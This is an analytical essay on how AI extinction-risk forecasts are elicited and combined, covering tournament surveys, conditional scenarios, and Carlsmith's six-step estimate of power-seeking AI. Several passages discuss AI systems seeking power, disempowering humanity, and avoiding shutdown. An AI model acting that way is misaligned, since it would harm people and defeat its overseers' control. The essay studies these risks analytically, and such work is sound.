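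The same survey contains a second mismatch, in its answers about when AGI will arrive. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Among all experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can't explain gaps that large, but some people may "agree" with a statement they think is less than 50% likely.

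Asking about the dates together didn't prevent every mistake. In an online discussion of the results, one participant recalled teammates who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and another remembered answers at least as baffling. A few such answers would barely change a median. Nobody seems to have published a count of them, and Grilo's analysis covers only the answers for 2100, but the organizers have released the raw data, so counting them should be easy.

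### From 2100 to the next thousand years

In a follow-up in April and May 2023, the institute had the 22 people whose forecasts Karger described work together to find out why they disagreed about AI risk, a method called adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 worried participants were all domain experts, found through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried participant worked 31.

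According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The definition covered extinction and any collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps the population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited events outside the project, saying that politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

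Over the next thousand years, the groups' medians were 30% and 40%. The institute had widened the outcome as well as the time horizon, so the fall in the ratio between the medians from 167 to 1.3 may overstate how closely the groups agree about the long run. The longer question also covered a 50% fall in population caused by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

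Almost all of the convergence came from the sceptics, whose figure rose 250-fold while the worried group's doubled. By a rough calculation, the longer horizon would multiply the sceptics' 0.12% by about 13 if the yearly risk were constant, as before. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times their median for extinction. If widening the outcome had a similar effect here, the two changes together would raise the sceptics' figure to about 8%.

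The increase from 8% to 30% is another factor of nearly four. The sceptics may expect the yearly risk to rise after 2100, or they may think a miserable future is much more likely than a deadly one. The answer format may also have raised the figure, because the institute divided the harms into outcomes that couldn't overlap. If people judged each outcome separately and the institute added up their answers, support theory predicts a higher total than from a single question.

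The 5.6 is a guess based on different thresholds, so this doesn't settle how much the longer period and the wider set of harms each contributed. Two more medians would settle it, one for an existential catastrophe within a thousand years and one for the wider set of harms by 2100. The institute's explanation of the dispute gives reason to think that both changes mattered. The groups disagreed about how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant domain, which matters less over a thousand years than over 77. They also disagreed about whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI, which matters less when the outcome doesn't require it.

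The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about 2100, but they expected to learn little by then about who was right. One of the best events they found was the result of tests of whether AI systems can operate on their own and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning the result would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

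### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers (presumably counting each date as a separate question). *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the tournament's organizers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports how much probability each group had given to what happened. Four of the outcomes concerned progress in AI.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
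|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run before the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but *the extinction tournament* cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4, released in early 2023, at $63 million.

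A general distrust of new technology can't explain these errors, because both groups expected too much from climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 600,000. The true figure was about 10,000. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change.

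Later forecasts also often underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. The largest error was in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, where the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem.

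Some forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecasters expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Their predictions were also about right for a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low for a test of hacking skills. In August 2025, Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach only 32% by the end of 2026, and was still more optimistic than most of the institute's panel. Todd had put too much weight on the slower trend of earlier years, and says that later forecasts, made after correcting this, were more accurate.

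The misses matter much more for the 2030 risk figures than for the 2100 ones. Suppose that AI can cause a catastrophe only after AGI arrives, that the risk comes immediately, and that its size doesn't depend on the date. A superforecaster who responded to faster progress by raising the chance of AGI by 2030 from 1% to 30% would then have to raise the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from 0.01% to 0.3%. The same forecaster already gave AGI a 75% chance by 2100, so even certainty that it would arrive by then would raise the chance of catastrophe by 2100 only from 2.13% to about 2.8%.

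Actual forecasters may revise more than this. According to *the extinction tournament*, the estimate for an AI catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 6% to 15% in the year after the tournament began. The earlier arrival of AI alone can't easily explain the rise, though it could also make AI more dangerous by leaving less time to make it safe. The institute contacted a few of the tournament's forecasters again in May 2023, and most had not changed their forecasts.

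Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks may still have judged accurately how slowly it would change the world. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment so far. A catastrophe by 2030 depends both on what AI can do and on how quickly it changes the world.

The accuracy record is even less help in deciding whose figure for 2100 to believe. When the institute compared individuals' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, the correlations were all close to zero, although the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI and gave lower risks. Many of the short-range questions could not have favoured either side because, according to Morris, experts and superforecasters agreed on them while disagreeing strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to help predict.

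Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would provide little evidence about which group's forecasts were better. The superforecasters gave this outcome a 99.99% chance and the AI experts gave it 99.65%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would favour them by a factor of 1.11.

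## Forecasts that assume advanced AI arrives

Tournament participants forecast extinction from AI without assuming anything about how the technology would develop. Many of them later filled in the survey, in which the organizers asked them to assume that advanced AI arrives by 2070 and give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. One version assumed AGI, which the organizers defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. The other assumed transformative AI (TAI), defined as before by its effect on world output. Hadshar reports the medians.

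| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, assuming TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, assuming TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The conditional answers come from 78 superforecasters and 23 experts. The top row is lower than the tournament medians of 0.38% and 3% because it covers only people who also filled in the later survey. When the same superforecasters are compared, assuming AGI raises their figure 4.4-fold. Comparing their conditional figure with the 0.38% tournament median would make the increase look like 2.6-fold.

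Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 removes only a little of the disagreement between the groups. The experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it. Most of the dispute must therefore be about what AGI would do rather than whether it will arrive. The rough calculation from the tournament's own forecasts supports this, since it implied that the experts' probability of AGI causing extinction by 2100 is about seven times the superforecasters'.

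Moving the horizon to 2200 triples the superforecasters' median but raises the experts' by only a sixth. If humanity reaches 2100 after developing AGI, these medians imply a 2% chance of extinction in the following century for the superforecasters and 1.1% for the experts. The superforecasters therefore seem more worried than the experts about the next century, despite being less worried about this one. But in the TAI version of the question the two figures are almost equal, at about 2%, and with only 23 experts the reversal may be noise.

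### Extinction from any cause

The rows of the table describe slightly different events. In the tournament, participants forecast extinction caused by AI, with the 5,000-person threshold. In the later survey, the organizers asked for "the probability of human extinction" without defining the term further or naming a cause, so extinction caused by an asteroid would also count.

The other named causes are too small to explain the rise from 0.225% to 1%. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.074% from nuclear war, about 0.012% from pandemics and 0.0043% from natural disasters other than disease, or 0.09% in total. However, their separate median forecast for extinction from all causes was 1%. Taken literally, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% whether or not they assume AGI.

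Few of them can have meant that. Having just read a sentence about AGI, they may well have answered about extinction from AI, whatever the question covered. The 1% for all causes is also hard to explain, because the named causes, including AI at 0.38%, add up to only 0.47%. Superforecasters either attributed half the risk to unlisted causes or rounded to 1% when asked a broad question. Depending on the baseline, assuming AGI multiplies their estimate by one to four. A repeat of the survey could settle this by asking everyone about extinction from AI and from all causes, with and without the assumption.

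### The risk left over if AGI comes late

The weighted-average test also requires the chance of AGI by 2070. If a superforecaster puts it at 13%, AGI by 2070 contributes 13% of 1%, or 0.13 percentage points, to the unconditional 0.225%. The remaining 0.095 points must come from the 87% chance that AGI does not arrive by then, so the risk without AGI by 2070 is about 0.11%. For an AI expert who puts AGI by 2070 at 20%, the contribution is 1.2 points of the unconditional 2%, and the risk without AGI by 2070 is 1%.

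The expert's 1% risk of extinction from AI applies to futures without AGI by 2070, which include those where AGI arrives between 2071 and 2100. If it arrives then in half of these futures, and all the danger comes from AGI, the expert's figure implies that a late arrival carries a 2% risk of extinction by 2100, compared with 6% for an earlier one. The superforecaster's figures would be 0.22% and 1%. Both pairs of figures are plausible, because a late AGI has fewer years before 2100 in which to kill everyone and people have had longer to prepare for it.

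The result depends heavily on the probability of AGI, though. If the probability of AGI by 2070 is 22.5% for the superforecaster, or 33% for the expert, futures with AGI by then account for all of the unconditional risk. Any higher probability would require a negative risk in the remaining futures, which is impossible. The tournament's median forecasts for AGI were above these limits. AI experts gave a 46% chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, so their forecast must pass 22.5% well before 2070 unless nearly all the increase comes at the end of the century.

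The medians therefore fail the test if one uses the tournament's forecasts of AGI, but this isn't good evidence that individual forecasters contradicted themselves. As with Ana, Ben and Chloe, a group's medians can fail even when each member's forecasts pass. The tournament also defined AGI by whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists, a looser standard than AI that can fully replace human labor, and only five AI experts answered that question.

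The TAI figures easily pass this check. Superforecasters gave TAI a 3.8% chance of arriving by 2070 and AI experts gave it 15%, which implies a risk without TAI of 0.19% for superforecasters and 1.8% for experts. The experts' 1.8% isn't far below the 3% they gave with TAI, so they apparently see an economic boom as a much weaker warning sign than machines that can do all human work.

### Counting the years from arrival

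The condition "AGI by 2070" leaves open when AGI arrives, and therefore how many years of risk fall before 2100. Suppose two people agree that AGI brings a constant 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. One expects AGI in 2035, which leaves 65 years of risk, and estimates a 6.3% chance of extinction by 2100. The other expects it in 2065 and estimates 3.4%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nearly two, even though they agree on the yearly risk.

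A survey can ask about a technology's effects separately from its arrival date by measuring the time horizon from when the technology arrives. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists at some point, then asked for the chance that worldwide technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of that point, and within 30 years. The median answers were 20% for two years and 80% for 30 years. With this wording, someone who expects HLMI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2090 forecast over the same length of time after its arrival.

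The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same two periods in an earlier survey, but asked about a different event, the arrival of machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Their respondents' medians were 10% within two years of HLMI and 75% within 30, which is a nearly constant hazard of about 5% a year. The AI Impacts medians imply a hazard of about 11% a year at first, which then falls to an average of 5%. Researchers apparently think a sudden acceleration is most likely in the years just after HLMI, but most of them still expect it to take longer than two years.

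Answers of this kind have to be combined with a forecast of the arrival date before they can say anything about a calendar year. If f(a) is the chance that HLMI arrives in year a, and G(s) is the chance of the event within s years of arrival, the chance of the event by year T is

F(T) = Σ f(a) × G(T − a),

added up over every arrival year up to T. Someone who thinks HLMI will arrive in either 2040 or 2070, with even odds, should give a 40% chance of much faster progress by 2070. That is half of 80%, with nothing added for an arrival in 2070 itself.

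AI Impacts has not asked about extinction this way, but its survey answers on technological progress are relevant. In the earlier example about answer formats, the 5% risk came the moment HLMI arrived. If the dangers of HLMI take as long to appear as its effects on technology, that example overstates the risk in the first decade. Asking researchers for the chance of extinction within two, ten and 30 years of AGI would show whether they expect such a delay.

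### Slow and rapid progress

In its May and June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts conditional on the pace of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the same panel's medians without assuming a scenario. Catastrophe is defined as before.

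| AI catastrophe, expert medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute says rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for the two later dates but too low for 2030. A larger ratio for 2030 makes sense because AI in the slow scenario is still only an assistant that year, so it has few ways to kill 800 million people. By 2050, it may have caught up with AI in the rapid scenario.

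More surprisingly, the ratio between the risks after rapid and slow progress stops falling. If no catastrophe has occurred by 2050, the medians imply a risk over the next 50 years of 1% after a slow start and 5.3% after a rapid one. Someone who thinks slow progress before 2030 only delays advanced AI by 10 or 20 years should expect the two risks to be much closer by 2050.

The medians fit three explanations. The experts may believe that extra time makes AI permanently safer. In their written responses, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The experts may also take slow progress before 2030 as a sign that advanced AI is very far off. Or they may simply have decided that rapid progress was about five times as dangerous and applied that factor to every later date.

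Each unconditional figure lies between the two conditional ones, as the weighted-average test requires. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the unconditional medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 would imply a 24%, 25% and 38% chance of rapid progress, respectively. One person can't consistently hold all three estimates, but the panel's surveys have also used a moderate scenario, and its risk could explain the difference.

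In 2025, the average expert on the panel expected 28% of panelists to choose "slow" as the best description of progress by 2030 and 23% to choose "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". If we treat these shares as probabilities, the risk under moderate progress has to be about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. All three figures are between those for slow and rapid progress, so the panel's forecasts pass the consistency check.

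Very different numbers would also pass the test. As described earlier, the same panel's medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and the institute's definition of AGI in that forecast covered only non-physical work. On that view, AI that also matches the best humans at physical tasks by 2030 should be quite unlikely. If the chance of rapid progress is 5% instead of 23%, and the chance of slow progress stays the same, the moderate scenario's risks become 0.34%, 2.2% and 5.9%. These are also possible, so passing the test is little evidence of how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

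The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The medians were 10% with no scenario assumed and 15% assuming rapid AI progress. Subtracting the medians for AI-caused catastrophe leaves 5 percentage points in each case. Subtracting medians is only a rough method, but the result suggests that the experts expect rapid AI progress to raise the risk from AI without much changing the risk from other causes.

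The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. On September 10, 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the experts' unconditional figures. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Each model also predicted the highest score any AI would have six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. When a model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42. The experts' factor was 12.5, but the assumptions aren't comparable, because a somewhat better score next March is a much smaller surprise than AI that can do everything by 2030.

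### What counts as slow

Critics had already objected to the panel's scenarios in November 2025, when the institute published its first results. That survey asked respondents whether a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario would best match AI progress by the end of 2030, with no option for "none of these". Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, argued that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI.

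In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It reviews the scientific literature as well as a capable PhD student, writes songs that listeners rate as highly as those from major labels, and plans and books a family vacation. Household robots load dishwashers in some modern homes, though slowly and with occasional help. But AI "rarely" produces new, workable solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories.

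Bouchard worried that calling the lowest scenario "slow" would anchor people. Someone who sees three scenarios, all with substantial progress, may conclude that the organizers consider stagnation too unlikely to mention. The laboratory results on partition dependence support this concern. Bouchard wanted the lowest option to be a world in which AI barely improves.

One of the institute's researchers replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario or more than the rapid one, and that the panelists could understand this. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI could already do what the slow scenario described. The researcher added that every extra scenario makes the survey longer, and that tired people give worse answers.

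Those defences of the design are reasonable, but they don't rule out anchoring. Testing for it would require showing a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios. The researcher said the institute was including framing tests in the panel's surveys and would publish more about them.

The institute did change its report, which had said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The researcher first agreed to add that this meant the chance that "rapid" would be the best match of the three options. By December 2, the institute had also fixed the mix-up between vote shares and probabilities described earlier. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

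The dispute affects how to read the 2026 catastrophe figures, because the institute summarizes the slow scenario there in similar terms. The 0.08% figure is the risk by 2030 in a world where AI becomes a very good assistant. The risk would presumably be lower if AI stopped improving.

The slow scenario now looks too slow in one respect. It describes AI that still rarely solves difficult problems in 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, after the experts had answered in May and June. Household robots could still progress more slowly than the scenario describes, so it might remain the best match overall. But the 0.08% is conditional on that match, so its relevance today depends on how likely the match still seems.

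### Conditions that would change forecasters' minds

AGI is the usual condition in these surveys, but other events may matter more to respondents' forecasts. To find such events, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for *Conditional Trees*. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change that probability.

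The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't. The weighted-average test links these three answers. Suppose someone puts extinction at 1%, gives a warning event a 10% chance, and would raise their extinction estimate to 5% if the event occurred. They must then lower it to about 0.56% if the event doesn't occur, because 10% of 5% plus 90% of 0.56% is 1%. An event that people consider very unlikely can therefore change their extinction estimate greatly if it happens, but barely changes it if it doesn't.

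McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the expected effect of its answer on a person's forecast, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The highest average score, 6.34%, went to a question about whether AI would cause many deaths and the response would be ineffective. A popular forecasting site question about whether machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14%.

So these superforecasters expected to learn very little about extinction from finding out whether AI matches people, which many surveys assume it will. This fits the follow-up survey, in which superforecasters gave only 1% when asked to assume AGI. But a low score can also mean that they were already fairly sure of the answer, and the average score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

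Of the 13 new questions in the comparison, nine scored higher than all ten popular questions from forecasting sites. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The experts, who on average put the chance of extinction at 17%, gave more weight than the superforecasters to whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human goals. But the experts were all highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't show whether training or prior opinion explains the difference. The superforecasters also answered quickly, and the events they were asked about were unlikely and far in the future.

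A condition can also resolve one disagreement without resolving another. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computing power and how efficiently AI methods use it.

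The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

The experts and superforecasters also forecast four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar factors when they assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, so the gap remained.

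Part of the reason may be that the two groups interpreted a threefold acceleration differently. In their explanations, experts generally took it to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided, with some assuming a much less advanced technology. METR warns that the results are only suggestive, since there were so few participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

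Another condition in the pilot changed little because people already expected it to be met. Many participants thought that AI would surpass human scores on a set of day-long research tasks by 2027 anyway. The rules of probability limit what such an assumption can do. If A is the condition and C is the outcome, then

P(C given A) ≤ P(C) / P(A).

If someone is 95% sure the condition will be met and their unconditional estimate is 8%, their conditional estimate can be at most 8.4%. The tournament's median AI expert gave AGI an 87% chance of arriving by 2100. For someone with that view, assuming AGI arrives by then likewise can't consistently raise the probability of extinction by 2100 by more than 15% in relative terms. As people grow surer that advanced AI will arrive soon, their conditional and unconditional estimates should converge.

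### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

The panel put the probability of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These figures don't show that a government could remove four-fifths of the risk by turning rapid progress into slow progress, because a forecaster who assumes rapid progress also infers other things about the world.

Suppose there is an even chance of an all-out race between countries to build advanced AI. Progress is rapid in 80% of futures with a race and in 20% of those without one. Racing countries neglect safety, so the chance of catastrophe is 6% with a race and 0.5% without one, regardless of how fast progress is. Since 80% of the futures with rapid progress involve a race, a consistent forecaster puts catastrophe at 4.9% given rapid progress and 1.6% given slow progress. Slowing progress without ending the race would not reduce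 the risk, even though the forecast is three times as high given rapid progress.

The experts presumably think speed itself matters, since they wrote that it leaves society less time to adapt. The share of their fivefold difference that comes from speed itself is unknown. The institute claims only that its scenarios help "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress.

The AI models' forecasts are an even clearer case. A high benchmark score in March 2027 would be evidence that AI is advancing faster than expected and will probably keep doing so, but the score itself could hardly cause a catastrophe by 2030. If a company met the condition by training its model specifically for the benchmarks, the danger would stay about the same.

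A condition can also lower the stated risk. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 excludes every future in which a nuclear war or pandemic wipes out humanity before anyone builds it. This lowers the probability of extinction from causes other than AI in the follow-up survey, even though AGI did not prevent those disasters.

A forecast conditional on a policy can also reflect what forecasters infer about why the policy was adopted. A forecaster told to assume that governments have strictly limited AI development by 2035 may infer that something frightening happened first. Their estimated probability of catastrophe could then rise even if they are convinced that the limits work. To find out what people think a policy would achieve, a survey has to hold the rest of the world fixed, for example by describing the situation in 2030 in detail and asking for the risk with and without the policy.

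## Estimates built from conditional steps and estimates by named forecasters

A forecaster can also build an unconditional probability from conditional ones by splitting the path to catastrophe into steps and giving each step a probability that assumes all the earlier ones have happened. The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The estimate covers only existential catastrophes that happen by 2070 because humans lose control of AI systems that seek power.

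### Carlsmith's six steps

The steps are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans to reach objectives and understand what they could do with power over people. The last two columns below come from multiplying Carlsmith's answers.

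| Step | Carlsmith's answer | Chance of getting this far | Chance of catastrophe from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 38% |
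| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | – |

The time horizon mostly affects the first step, the only one about when the technology arrives. The other five are mainly about how dangerous it is. Dropping the first step leaves 7.9%, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. Someone who now puts the first step at 95% but agrees with Carlsmith about the rest would estimate 7.5% instead of 5.1%.

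The 2070 deadline also applies to the later steps. If APS systems become feasible in 2065, they have only five years to disempower humanity before the deadline. The 7.9% estimate therefore excludes any catastrophe they cause after 2070, and Carlsmith says that a later date would raise the numbers. The conditional estimate rises to 9.9% if the condition also includes strong incentives to build the systems.

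In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Even certainty that APS systems would arrive by 2070 would bring the original estimate only to 7.9% with the other steps unchanged, so Carlsmith must also have become more worried about the later steps or about other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith reports that the original 5% estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations seemed most important at the time. Using low and high answers for every step gave a range of 1% to 40%.

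### The same steps, answered by other people

Twelve reviewers answered some or all of the same questions. Their overall figures ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table shows some of these figures, along with the medians of a group of superforecasters.

| | APS systems by 2070 | Product of the steps | Product without the first step | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% | 0.00002% |
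| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 1.7% | 17% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 44% | 57% | 65% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |

Wallace, a philosopher, gives an overall estimate of 2%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, almost entirely because Wallace assigns a lower probability to the first step, that APS systems become feasible. If they do, Wallace's answers imply a 17% chance that they disempower humanity by 2070, about twice Carlsmith's figure. (Wallace left the sixth step blank, so the 17% includes disempowerment that might not be catastrophic.) Thorstad, also a philosopher, thinks APS systems are more likely than Carlsmith does but sees almost no danger in them. Wallace's and Thorstad's overall figures are both lower than Carlsmith's, so a list of overall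 figures would not show how much the two disagree.

Two reviewers were more pessimistic than the products of their conditional probabilities implied. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel says that his product of 0.4% surprised him and that a direct guess would have been closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was also higher than his product, partly because he distrusted multiplying many steps.

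The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the steps, and Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Their medians for the first four steps multiply to about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars' worth of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 14%. But they gave a 5% chance that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, where Carlsmith had said 40%, and a 40% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, where Carlsmith had said 95%. Carlsmith considers the last step largely an ethical question. Leaving it out reduces the gap between Carlsmith's product and the superforecasters' from 25-fold to tenfold.

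The superforecasters' direct answer was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. This gap doesn't necessarily show that multiplying steps produces low numbers because, as with Ana, Ben and Chloe, medians may not multiply correctly even when each person's answers do. In the first round, in September 2022, the product of the medians was 0.9%, higher than the median overall answer of 0.3%.

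The individual answers from that round are more useful. For 12 of the 21 superforecasters, the overall answer was the product of their steps, allowing for rounding. Most of the group therefore seem not to have made a separate judgment, even though the survey asked whether their direct estimate would differ. Three gave answers clearly higher than their product, including one who went from 0.007% to 5% and another who went from 0.4% to 15%. One went down, from 16% to 12%. The other five are hard to compare, and one of them answered "20% or around 0%".

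The same superforecasters gave a 6% chance that loss of control over AGI would destroy humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070. Dividing their direct estimate of 1% by the 80% chance they gave APS systems yields only 1.25%. The extra 130 years may account for much of the increase, but the condition also changed. They gave AGI only a 40% chance by 2070, half their figure for APS systems, so they must have had a more powerful technology in mind.

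### Whether long chains give low answers

Critics call the suspected error the multiple-stage fallacy, a name that comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Part of their argument is that hedging on each step makes the final estimate too low. If each of six steps deserves 95% but a cautious person assigns each one only 80%, multiplying them gives 26% instead of 74%.

People may also fail to take the earlier steps fully into account when estimating later ones. For example, AI might be equally likely to be hard or easy to control, with each of three bad events having a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each event considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But the first bad event is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, so the second should get 82%, and the third, after the first two, should get 89%. The correct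 total is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

Hedging can also raise the total, though. A person who answers 50% at every step will report 12.5% after three steps and 1.6% after six, so hedging pulls people toward a number that depends on the length of the chain. Both figures are far below Kokotajlo's estimate but far above Thorstad's. If Thorstad had hedged by raising every answer below 5% to 5%, the product would have been about 500 times as high.

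An estimate also depends on which outcome the chain of steps leads to. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who later gave the Harvard talk, calls Carlsmith's 5% "much too low" and thinks that survival is what requires many things to go right. If survival required six steps and a cautious person gave each of them 80%, the chance of catastrophe would be 74%. Soares assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the steps of a shorter, three-step chain, which gives 77%.

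In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Lifland also argues that Carlsmith's steps lead readers to picture a particular AI system and ask whether it would disempower humanity. Lifland would rather ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. The number of developers then matters much more. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Carlsmith agrees that such a state is important but objects that asking about good futures in general would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and disasters unrelated to AI.

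Carlsmith accepts that chains can mislead and that this one omits some routes to catastrophe. For example, someone might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or less capable systems might seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The adjusted estimate still excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI that works as intended. Lifland estimates 30% for the six steps and 35–40% for existential catastrophe involving AI in any way. The second figure is higher because it covers a broader outcome, so the difference is not evidence about whether multiplication is biased.

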